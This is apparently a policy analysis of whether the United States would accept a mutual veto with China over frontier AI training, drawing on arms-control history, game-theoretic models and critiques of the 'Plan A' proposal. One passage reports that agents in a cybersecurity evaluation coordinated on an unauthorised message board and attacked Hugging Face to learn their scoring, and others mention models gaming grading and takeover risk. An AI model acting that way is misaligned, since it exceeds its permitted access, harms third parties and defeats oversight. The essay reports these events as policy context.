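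Coe and Vaynman also use their theory to explain why the 1964 freeze failed and SALT I succeeded. By the time of SALT I, satellites could count missile silos without anyone's permission. But the Soviet Union had also caught up by then, which is how Kieninger explains the different outcomes. Because both things changed, we cannot tell from these two cases which mattered more.

The MIRV decision fits Coe and Vaynman's theory less well. McCloy's committee thought that American intelligence could verify a ban without inspectors, yet the White House did not want a ban. Coe and Vaynman argue that a belief in superiority cannot by itself prevent a deal, since even a government that wants to stay ahead should prefer to spend less doing so. That requires a deal that keeps the leader ahead, and Brezhnev refused such a deal in 1973.

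Openness would be a serious danger under a veto over AI, since a reviewer who learned enough to judge a training run might also learn how to copy it or attack the data centre. Gan's estimates of how long a pause could last omit this danger because they count only the resources spent on monitoring.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles suggests a partial solution. The Americans first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. They replaced that proposal with limited access and a sensor that could check whether a missile leaving a factory was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. A sealed chip that reported only the size of a training run would work on the same principle.

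The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the best example of a state accepting an equal limit on weapons it had more of. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In return, Moscow got rid of American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, which may have been worth more to it than its advantage in numbers.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

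Governments ordered the battleships and missiles in these cases and could cancel them. Private companies decide whether to train frontier models and expect to earn money from them, so a government that signed a limit would have to impose it on those companies. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy whatever condition would lift a limit on AI, whether or not the danger had passed.

AI also changes faster than these weapons did. Battleships took years to build, and the Soviet Union began testing MIRVs about five years after the first American test. China trails the American frontier in AI by months. Finke adds that governments are likely to revise their view of AI's risks and benefits more quickly than in other fields, so they would want an agreement that is easier to leave.

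A country that gave up a battleship lost nothing its civilian economy needed. AI is more like aviation in the 1920s, when the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify the line between civilian and military aviation. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the general problem of states wanting to restrain a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. A limit on frontier training would also restrict models that companies want to use for medicine or software, so the leader would give up more than leading powers did under most arms treaties.

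The treaties also differed from a veto. When Nixon signed SALT I, he knew how many missiles the United States could keep, and he did not need Brezhnev's permission to improve them. Under a symmetric veto, the United States would have needed Brezhnev's approval before each test of a new missile. No leading power appears to have given a rival that kind of control.

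## Would greater fear of AI make the United States more willing?

Greater fear of AI would make the United States more willing to accept a symmetric veto if its leaders feared frontier training itself and believed Chinese restraint would make them safer. The events of 2026 have frightened many people who build AI and much of the American public, but the officials who would have to sign an agreement have mostly responded by supervising American companies more closely and promising to stay ahead of China.

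### How fear enters the decision

A country gains nothing by winning the AI race if the race ends in a catastrophe that destroys both winner and loser. In the main example of Aarne and Petrie's model, the leading country therefore joins an equal agreement once it puts the risk of such a catastrophe above 16.7 percent. The decision depends on its government's estimate of the risk, so a president who thinks the risk is 5 percent will race even if it is actually 50 percent.

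The example also assumes that an agreement removes the whole danger. With the same illustrative values, racing is worth 1.2 × (1 − *p*) to the leader, where *p* is the risk of catastrophe in a race. An agreement that leaves a risk *q* is worth 1 − *q*. If the agreement halves the risk, the leader joins only when it puts *p* above about 29 percent. If the agreement removes a fifth of the risk, the leader joins only when it puts *p* above 50 percent. If the leader thinks an agreement would not reduce the risk at all, it refuses even if it is very afraid of catastrophe.

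So it matters what officials fear. Someone who mainly fears terrorists with AI tools will want to control who can use finished models, which a veto over training does only indirectly. Someone who fears what China would do with powerful AI wants to block Chinese training while American training continues. The veto appeals most to people who think that training a more capable model is dangerous whoever does it, and that Chinese laboratories would soon train one if American laboratories stopped. Even they would have to believe that Beijing would comply.

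### What the people who build AI believe

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They judged that in mid-2025 neither government was concerned enough about superintelligence to halt development, but they believed the political will would appear if world leaders understood the danger.

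Many experts already took the danger seriously. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI could outperform people at every task. They also cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. His range includes the model's break-even risk, and his company kept training AI. Scher and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem. A worried developer may continue because it expects the others to.

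The danger became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by the Center for American Progress, called the attack "by far the most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like.

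An agent that seeks a better score is not trying to take over the world, but that doesn't reassure Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026).

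Later that month, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In tests, the companies had found these models hard to contain. Some employees thought engineers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Only the second view directly supports a veto over training, because a company can avoid an unsafe release by not releasing the model. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, which is a reason to intervene earlier.

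Company heads have also called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures can catch up. Amodei did so on 12 September, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed, according to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Earlier that month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, quotes his warning that people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hyams sits on the board of a political group that supports AI guardrails.

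People who resign in protest or talk to reporters are not a random sample of AI researchers. It is harder to dismiss the concerns of competing companies' chief executives on those grounds, though *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies have called such concerns overblown or self-serving.

### What the public believes

Ordinary Americans are worried too. In a Politico poll in September, 63 percent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

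These numbers do not translate into a value for *p*, because a "real possibility" could mean 1 percent to one person and 50 percent to another. Because wording also affects the results, Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle answer. Opinion clearly leans negative, but how strongly is less clear.

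Fear of AI has grown among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. This change puts less political pressure on a Republican president than it would on a Democrat. Still, in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats said that AI was developing too quickly.

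When the same pollsters asked about the government's priorities, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Respondents could choose both, so the gap doesn't show that they would support a veto. When Politico's pollsters asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind, Americans were split, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. Giving Beijing a veto would probably get even less support, because it adds foreign control to the risk of falling behind.

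Much of the public's fear also concerns what people will do with AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said its poll showed that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans. Most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. A politician could satisfy most of these voters with stricter rules at home.

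### What officials did

Trump responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown the next day. He said "we can put guardrails" on AI, but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of things that would not happen. On 26 September, just after Xi's visit to Washington, he compared the fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes his reason for preferring not to combine the two countries' work: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This is essentially the leader's objection to a veto, and it does not depend on whether AI is dangerous.

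Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But the meeting led only to a dialogue and an emergency channel, with no limits on training.

Officials were more active at home. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and members of Congress demanded hearings. The Center for American Progress also points to a new Illinois law that will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, under voluntary commitments they had signed with Trump.

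Some politicians want to go further. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and his longtime adversary Steve Bannon jointly urged the government to slow the AI race (Oliphant, *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, 2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for a slowdown until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). In mid-September, however, Garekar described Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation.

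The domestic measures impose no requirements on China. They suggest that officials see more danger in AI than Trump's remarks imply, but not that officials expect an agreement with Beijing to reduce that danger. So Scher and colleagues' prediction has not really failed, since the president doesn't accept its premise, despite warnings from experts and the public.

### Fear as a reason to win

Fear of AI can also be a reason to race harder. Trump has said that winning would help address the technology's risks, and Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Racing is a reasonable response to fear of Chinese AI or of hackers, but it works much less well against loss of control, because the winner's own model might be the dangerous one.

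A more fearful United States could also act at home. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) imagines Xi telling Trump that a country worried about its own AI should do something about it. American companies carry out most frontier training runs, so Washington could restrain them without giving Beijing a veto.

In the pessimistic scenario Gan simulates, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if the United States and China both race. It falls to 29 percent if the United States alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27 percent if both countries pause for 12 months. In this scenario, China joining a 12-month pause lowers the risk by only two more percentage points.

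It matters much more after that, because a leader that paused alone for longer would let the follower overtake it. A mutual pause could continue, reducing the risk to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. These low figures depend on the large assumption that the first country to finish developing its AI ends the danger from both countries' programmes. If each programme stays dangerous until it finishes, a 24-month mutual pause leaves the risk at 79 percent. A leader who believed that would have much less reason to accept a veto in exchange for Chinese restraint.

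Acting alone can also backfire. One rule that Gan tests slows American development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling. It cuts the risk from the American programme, considered by itself, from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. This is because it slows the United States late in the process, when models are most dangerous, and lets the unrestrained Chinese programme catch up. A different rule lowers the global risk to 41 percent. Under it, American laboratories spend 5 percent of their compute on research into stronger models, instead of the 50 percent they would spend at full speed, and 25 percent on safety, instead of 5 percent. A government can therefore reduce the risk substantially on its own with the right rule, but an alarmed government may choose the wrong one.

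In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan propose another response, in which governments reform institutions and strengthen society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations adapt, which will be slower. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

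A government can build resilience without China's agreement, and resilience helps against the misuse that Quinnipiac's respondents feared most. Scher and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. They argue that even if engineers could eventually protect all critical computer systems, there would probably be a period when AI could attack those still unprotected. They also expect superintelligence to bring new technologies too dangerous to defend against. The disagreement is partly about whether superintelligence is coming. An official who agreed with Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could be quite worried about AI and still see little reason to accept a veto.

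Beijing would also have to believe that American fear was sincere. In a post before the September talks, which many observers took as a signal of China's conditions, the state broadcaster CCTV called for distinguishing "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". It added that the United States should first prove that any rules worked equally well against its own companies. If Washington announced its fears while tightening chip controls, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect an attempt to keep China behind. Restraint at home could substitute for an agreement, but it might also make one easier to reach by making the fear more believable.

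### When more fear makes a deal harder to keep

Even if fear persuades both countries to stop, it can weaken the threat that keeps them in the deal. In Gan's model of a mutual pause, each country complies partly because the other would resume racing if it discovered a secret training programme. That threat is credible only if the country making it would rather resume racing than let the cheating continue.

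In the main example, a renewed race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. A country that resumes regains its half of the control over the future, worth 2 if it survives, so the expected benefit is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. Extra development costs subtract 0.6, and the added risk to everything else the country values subtracts 0.2. The net gain is 0.4, so its rival should believe a threat to resume.

If the race carries an 80 percent risk, the expected benefit falls to 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, which is less than the development costs alone. A government that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused, and the rival would know it. Monitoring then could not deter cheating, because the country that discovered it would not respond.

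The table compares Gan's results at his baseline monitoring cost.

| Case | Risk if both countries race | When the threat to resume is credible | When the pause is supportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 40% | From the start | To month 18.9 |
| Full-speed development by one country carries a 75% risk | 80% | From month 6.1 | Months 6.1 to 10.4 |
| Full-speed development by one country carries a 25% risk | 28% | From the start | To month 0.1 |

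In the high-risk case, safety research during the pause gradually makes a renewed race more survivable. After 6.1 months, the threat to resume racing becomes credible, and it can sustain the pause until month 10.4. But for the first six months, the two countries would have to trust each other or enforce the pause some other way.

In the low-risk case, the threat works from the first day, but both countries gain less by avoiding a race. The pause can be supported for only about three days, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The three cases do not lie on a single curve, because Gan chose the risks in the main example directly and took the others from his simulations. But they show that a pause can fail because governments are too relaxed about AI or too frightened to respond to a violation.

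In Gan's model, countries can respond to cheating only by resuming development or waiting. A real government too frightened to race might instead threaten to sabotage the secret programme. A symmetric veto would also depend less on the threat to race, because the locked chips would block an unapproved run without anyone having to retaliate. But if China had enough unlocked chips for a secret run, a very frightened United States would face the same problem as in Gan's high-risk case.

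### What fear of nuclear war achieved

Finke uses nuclear weapons to argue that fear can make states accept controls they would otherwise resist. Many governments that signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty believed that, without international agreements, the danger of nuclear war would be unacceptable. He thinks this is why they let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear sites, despite the expense and the intrusion on their sovereignty. No international body had previously held that much control under a voluntary agreement.

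Finke assumes that governments negotiating limits on AI would fear it about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He notes that leading AI figures from the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the two dangers, and that states willing to negotiate would probably share this belief. Assuming so is sensible when designing a treaty, but Washington has yet to be convinced, and scientists' signatures are no substitute for its agreement. Nuclear negotiators could also point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas an American president can dismiss the worst AI incident so far.

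The comparison is also weaker for the leading power than for other states. The treaty obliges only countries without nuclear weapons to accept the inspections. The United States volunteered some civilian sites but did not have to submit its nuclear arsenal, its most important weapons programme, to anyone else's control.

John F. Kennedy's response to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 shows what a frightened leader might do. Finke cites Kennedy's estimate that the crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, about twice the break-even risk in Aarne and Petrie's example. The next year his government agreed with Moscow on an emergency communications link and the Limited Test Ban, but it kept testing underground, and the American nuclear stockpile grew until 1967.

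## Could different terms meet the leader's objection?

Different terms could meet part of the American objection to a symmetric veto, mainly the concern that Beijing could demand concessions in return for each approval. Terms that let the United States keep its lead are harder to write, because the chance to catch up is much of what China would gain from a deal.

### When the keyholders disagree

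Suppose the rules on AI chips in both countries allow training runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP and expire on 31 March. Washington wants new rules that allow 10²⁸, but Beijing says it will sign only if Washington lifts its export controls on chips. The dispute is invented, but Aarne and Petrie discuss all the deadlock rules in the table.

| Deadlock rule | What happens on 1 April | Beijing's leverage |
|---|---|---|
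| Chips lock | Neither country can use its locked AI chips | Very strong, because the United States has far more chips to lose |
| One keyholder can extend the current rules | Washington signs, and runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP continue | Weak, unless Washington urgently needs the higher limit |
| Two of three keyholders can extend the current rules | A third keyholder, such as a European bloc, decides whether the chips keep running | Strong only if the third keyholder sides with Beijing |
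| Chips fall back to a baseline | Ordinary use continues, but frontier research stops | Moderate, because American laboratories stop but banks and hospitals don't |

If the chips lock, both countries suffer, but the one that depends less on them can hold out longer. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research group Forethought of a proposal described below, puts the US share of the world's AI compute before any deal at 80 percent and China's at 8 percent. On those figures, the United States would lose ten times as much computing power as China.

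A one-signature extension favors whichever government prefers the current rules. In the example, it favors Beijing because the limit stays at 10²⁷. If the old rules had allowed training of any size, Washington could have kept extending them, and Beijing would have had to offer something in return for a limit. Combining a one-signature extension with permissive starting rules would therefore remove most of the leader's objection, but also most of the follower's reason to want the arrangement.

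Requiring a majority makes no difference when there are only two keyholders, because a majority of two is both of them. A third keyholder would break the tie, but Aarne and Petrie warn that any two of the three could then make demands of the third by threatening to shut down the chips.

The one-signature rule also makes cheating easier. After an accident, Washington and Beijing might both sign stricter rules, and one might then secretly extend the old rules for a few of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Chips could report which version they were running and refuse to go back to an earlier one, but a government could claim that the chips in its secret data centre were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's signing key inside a sealed device that numbers every signature, so that nobody could sign two conflicting sets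 of rules. They leave the details to further research.

A baseline would protect the ordinary economy, and it would do more than the other rules to make a refusal bearable. But the chips would need to distinguish frontier research from ordinary use, which Aarne and Petrie consider very challenging for early versions of the hardware. They suggest using separate chips for research and for running finished models. Even then, they expect major states to reject a rule that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely. The limit would also become less effective over time, as better algorithms let developers do dangerous things with the computation the baseline allows.

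Aarne and Petrie describe another option, a "ratchet", under which the rules can only become more permissive. The leader would know when it signed how strict the rules could ever be. The simplest way to build a ratchet is to let chip owners decline updates. But then nobody could make them fix a security flaw, and the two governments could not tighten the rules if AI proved more dangerous than they had thought.

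### Paying the leader to join

In the worked example of Aarne and Petrie's model, the follower can persuade the leader to join by offering concessions that raise the agreement's value to the leader from 1 to just above 1.08. The follower then gives up little more than a tenth of the 0.73 it gains by joining.

The follower must concede more if the leader values victory more highly. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, racing is worth 1.44 to the leader, and the follower would have to give up 0.44 of its 0.64 gain from the agreement. If winning is worth more than about 2.2, the required concession exceeds the follower's gain. The follower must also concede more if the agreement lets it catch up. If that makes the agreement worth only 0.8 to the leader, the follower must give up 0.28. These calculations assume that a concession is worth the same to both states, which is seldom true in trade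 or diplomacy.

China has plenty to offer. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists fields in which China leads, including rare earths, batteries, industrial robots and drones. Beijing could promise secure supplies of rare earths or accept limits on its robots. Part of the difficulty for China would be political, because its diplomats would have to explain why the country was making concessions for a right that the United States was getting too.

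The main weakness is timing. China could stop its rare-earth exports almost immediately once it no longer needed American goodwill, but the United States could not quickly recover a lead it had spent three years giving up. Washington would therefore want concessions that China could not easily take back, or that came before the locks.

Unequal ceilings on training compute would preserve the American lead more directly. The treaty might let American companies train with up to 10²⁸ FLOP and Chinese companies with up to 10²⁷, and the United States would not need China's approval for each run. China would have to formally accept second place, which it has refused to do in nuclear talks. Japan accepted a lower limit in the naval treaties and came to resent it.

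A ceiling on computation might not preserve the American lead. Moonshot came within five points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index with roughly a sixteenth of the computation. If Chinese laboratories kept learning from American ones, a tenfold difference in permitted computation could leave the United States only slightly ahead. The treaty could set the ceilings by capability instead, but inspectors would then need tests that a determined developer could not fool. Aarne and Petrie think such tests would be technically quite difficult to make.

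### Inspection without a veto

Under an inspection-only agreement, each country would let the other check that it is keeping to agreed limits, but neither could stop the other's chips from running. If China cheated, the United States would resume training. This removes the part of a veto that is hardest to defend in Washington, which is China's power to stop American computers. But China would lose its bargaining power, and the United States could leave the agreement whenever it liked.

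Aarne and Petrie think relying on inspection alone would probably be more stable than locking the chips, though it may sound weaker, because a cheat would gain less of a lead before the other side responded. With inspection alone, the victim can start racing the day it discovers the violation. With locks, if one country has secretly learned to break its own, the victim's chips are still locked, and the cheat can build up a lead while the victim works out how to free them.

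In their model, with the usual values, a state gains from cheating only if cheating gives it more than about a 74 percent chance of winning the race that follows. If inspectors catch violations quickly, two equal states each have close to an even chance, so cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.68, compared with 1 for staying in the agreement. If breaking a lock in secret raised the cheat's chance to 90 percent, cheating would be worth 1.22.

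The comparison is less helpful for the United States because it assumes two equal states, each with an even chance of winning. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning an open race gets a payoff of 1.08 from racing, even if inspectors catch its violation at once. In the model, it would therefore leave a perfectly monitored agreement for the same reason it refused to join. Inspection reduces the drawbacks of joining but does not by itself give the leader a reason to stay.

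The danger of a sudden collapse might give the leader a reason to stay in the agreement. Both countries would still own large numbers of unlocked chips, and if the agreement broke down, they could immediately use them for the methods it had prohibited. Aarne and Petrie expect the resulting race to be very fast and dangerous. If it raised the risk of catastrophe above the leader's break-even point of 16.7 percent, the leader would do better to stay. The agreement would then be stable because its failure would be so dangerous, which is uncomfortable to rely on.

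Aarne and Petrie would prefer locks in one case, where breaking the rules at scale for a few hours could bring a decisive victory and leave the victim no time to respond. In April 2025, they did not find such a quick victory plausible.

They also describe a much narrower use for a key. A government could make some of its chips "go missing" and deny knowing where they were. If every chip needed a regular licence to operate, the authorities could withhold it from any chip that was unaccounted for. A treaty could apply the foreign key only to missing chips and exempt declared data centres. An American government might accept this, since it would lose the use of only those chips it said it could not find.

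### Time limits and ways out

A leader that can leave an agreement risks less by joining it. Finke examined earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms deal mainly with a member that wants to leave early. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally bars a state from withdrawing unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

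The simplest solution is an expiry date, followed by a conference where members vote on an extension. The date is unambiguous, and governments have used this method before. But if AI companies expect the limits to lapse, they can spend the last year preparing to train as fast as possible. Opponents of the limits can also focus their lobbying on that date. In Gan's main example, a mutual pause would become impossible to support before the end of its second year, so the expiry date might have to come early.

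Finke recommends combining a fixed period with a new organisation, which members would set up at the start. At the end of the period, the organisation would specify the conditions under which AI development could safely continue. Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM Treaty both allow this but require the departing state to say what those circumstances are. A withdrawal can still be disputed. The United Nations, for example, still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

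Finke bases his four-month notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a data centre for a training run at the treaty's limit. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre allows 12 months, but he uses the record for a frontier facility, which is about four months. In a study of 86 international agreements, only 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less. Finke says the notice period would need to change if construction became faster.

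He assumes that the members cannot switch off each other's chips. If they could, a four-month notice period would create two new problems for the leader. First, under a veto over frontier runs, Beijing could refuse every American request during those months while Chinese laboratories kept training. With the values in Gan's main example, a follower six months behind closes more than two-fifths of the capability gap in the four months after the leader stops, so the United States could lose much of its lead while waiting to leave.

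The other problem is that American chips would still need Chinese signatures after the notice period ended. A right to withdraw would be of little use unless the locks opened automatically on the last day. Aarne and Petrie's guarantee processors have an internal clock to make rules expire, so engineers could presumably build this in. But a lock that opens four months after either side gives notice protects the follower much less than a permanent one.

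### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which tries to combine several of these terms. It is a year-by-year story of how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's announcement calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. Its writers give something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes their summary of the aim, a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would stop racing each other in secret.

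The two governments make the deal in 2029. Each regulates its own companies and sends auditors to the other's data centres. Companies publish how they train their models but keep the weights private. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a ceiling limits how capable new models may be, and both countries raise it at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those models for safety research.

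A company training below the ceiling would not need a foreign government's approval, so a ceiling is less intrusive than a case-by-case veto. But the two governments still have to agree on where to set the ceiling and which methods to ban. In one episode from the plan, set in 2031, a Chinese company comes close to building AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the president telephones Xi. *Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the plan's account: "They bargain and threaten. They yell at each other." Xi finally agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. In this case the leader blocks a Chinese project, a benefit that is easy to overlook while American companies are ahead.

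The plan enforces the deal through a scheme called mutually assured compute destruction. American chips need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips need them from the United States. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China builds its own in Canada. If one country breaks the deal, the other stops sending messages, destroys the first country's data centres, and expects the same in return.

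Plan A includes an operating-licence veto, the form that would be hardest for Beijing to accept. Unlike in the basic version, each government is supposed to use its veto only after a violation, and would lose its own new data centres by doing so. China would also have to admit American auditors and let American regulators object to its research. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a follow-up to the plan, argues that China would accept these terms because its present position is terrible and its leaders will probably realise this as American AI improves.

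### Does Plan A give away the American lead?

Plan A would let China catch up. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, told 80,000 Hours that letting other companies and countries reach the frontier is one of the plan's principles, because this stops any single company or government from controlling the most powerful AI. Plan A therefore has to persuade Americans that their lead is worth less than it appears.

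Kokotajlo's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) reproduce from the interview, implies that Americans have reason to fear an American victory. In both cases the leading power restrains itself to get a deal. But a country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident, whereas he thinks that under present conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. A president also could not use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator of the United States, but might be able to do so with superintelligence.

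His second answer is that the deal is reversible. If it fails, each country destroys the other's new data centres, and both return to something like their earlier positions. According to Forethought, the plan also lets countries keep a reserve of chips in "cold storage", safe from destruction and in the same proportions as before the deal. The United States would again have about ten times as much compute as China.

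Forethought doubts that destroying the new data centres would restore the American lead. By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent, so China has more than half as much as the United States, up from a tenth before. Destroying the new data centres would reverse that gain, but China would keep everything it had learned from a decade of published American research, and probably the latest chip technology too. If the data centres were left in place, China would also keep its larger share of compute when the new race began.

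It also doubts that the victim of a violation would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, a country doesn't attack because it expects retaliation. Under Plan A, the country that has kept its word must attack first, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return. If the United States cheated, China could either attack and accept that loss or keep its chips and join the race, which might well look better. The plan extends the threat to chip factories and robots, so carrying it out would eventually mean destroying most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems might have to make the decision instead of people, which is unlikely to reassure a government already worried about control.

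Delay also makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. In Plan A, software progress stops but chips keep accumulating, so total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

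Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, at least to begin with. The two countries would stop building AI chips and factories and let software improve slowly. It argues for this on safety grounds, but a freeze on chips would also keep the United States' share of compute near 80 percent, and China would presumably object to that. Better software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A overall, and thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

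*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements. Two governments would put their economies at each other's mercy, with only shouting and threats to resolve a dispute. Either could also use its power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might decide that its economy could survive without AI chips better than the American economy could, and cut off both. Nothing shows that an AI project has become dangerous as clearly as radar shows an incoming missile, so a leader in Washington would be accepting a definite danger in exchange for a vague one.

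One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thought that even improvised bargaining, with open research and a credible threat behind it, would be a significant improvement on the present race. He agreed that "the party falling behind will have more reason to want a deal" than the one in front. He added that if China caught up, the argument for China to sign would be weaker and the argument for the United States to sign would be stronger.

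Any agreement that relies on inspection faces a further criticism. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification can show whether a state is complying but cannot give it a reason to keep complying as its leaders and relative power change. He adds that the project's own assessment lists core inspection work as not started or not on track. *Introducing Plan A* expects the monitoring technology to be ready in one or two years.

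Since publishing the plan, Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American progress would also slow Chinese progress, which largely depends on it. Washington could begin without giving Beijing any veto. But in Gan's example the follower still catches up within twelve months, so if the United States halted completely, it could not wait long for China to respond.
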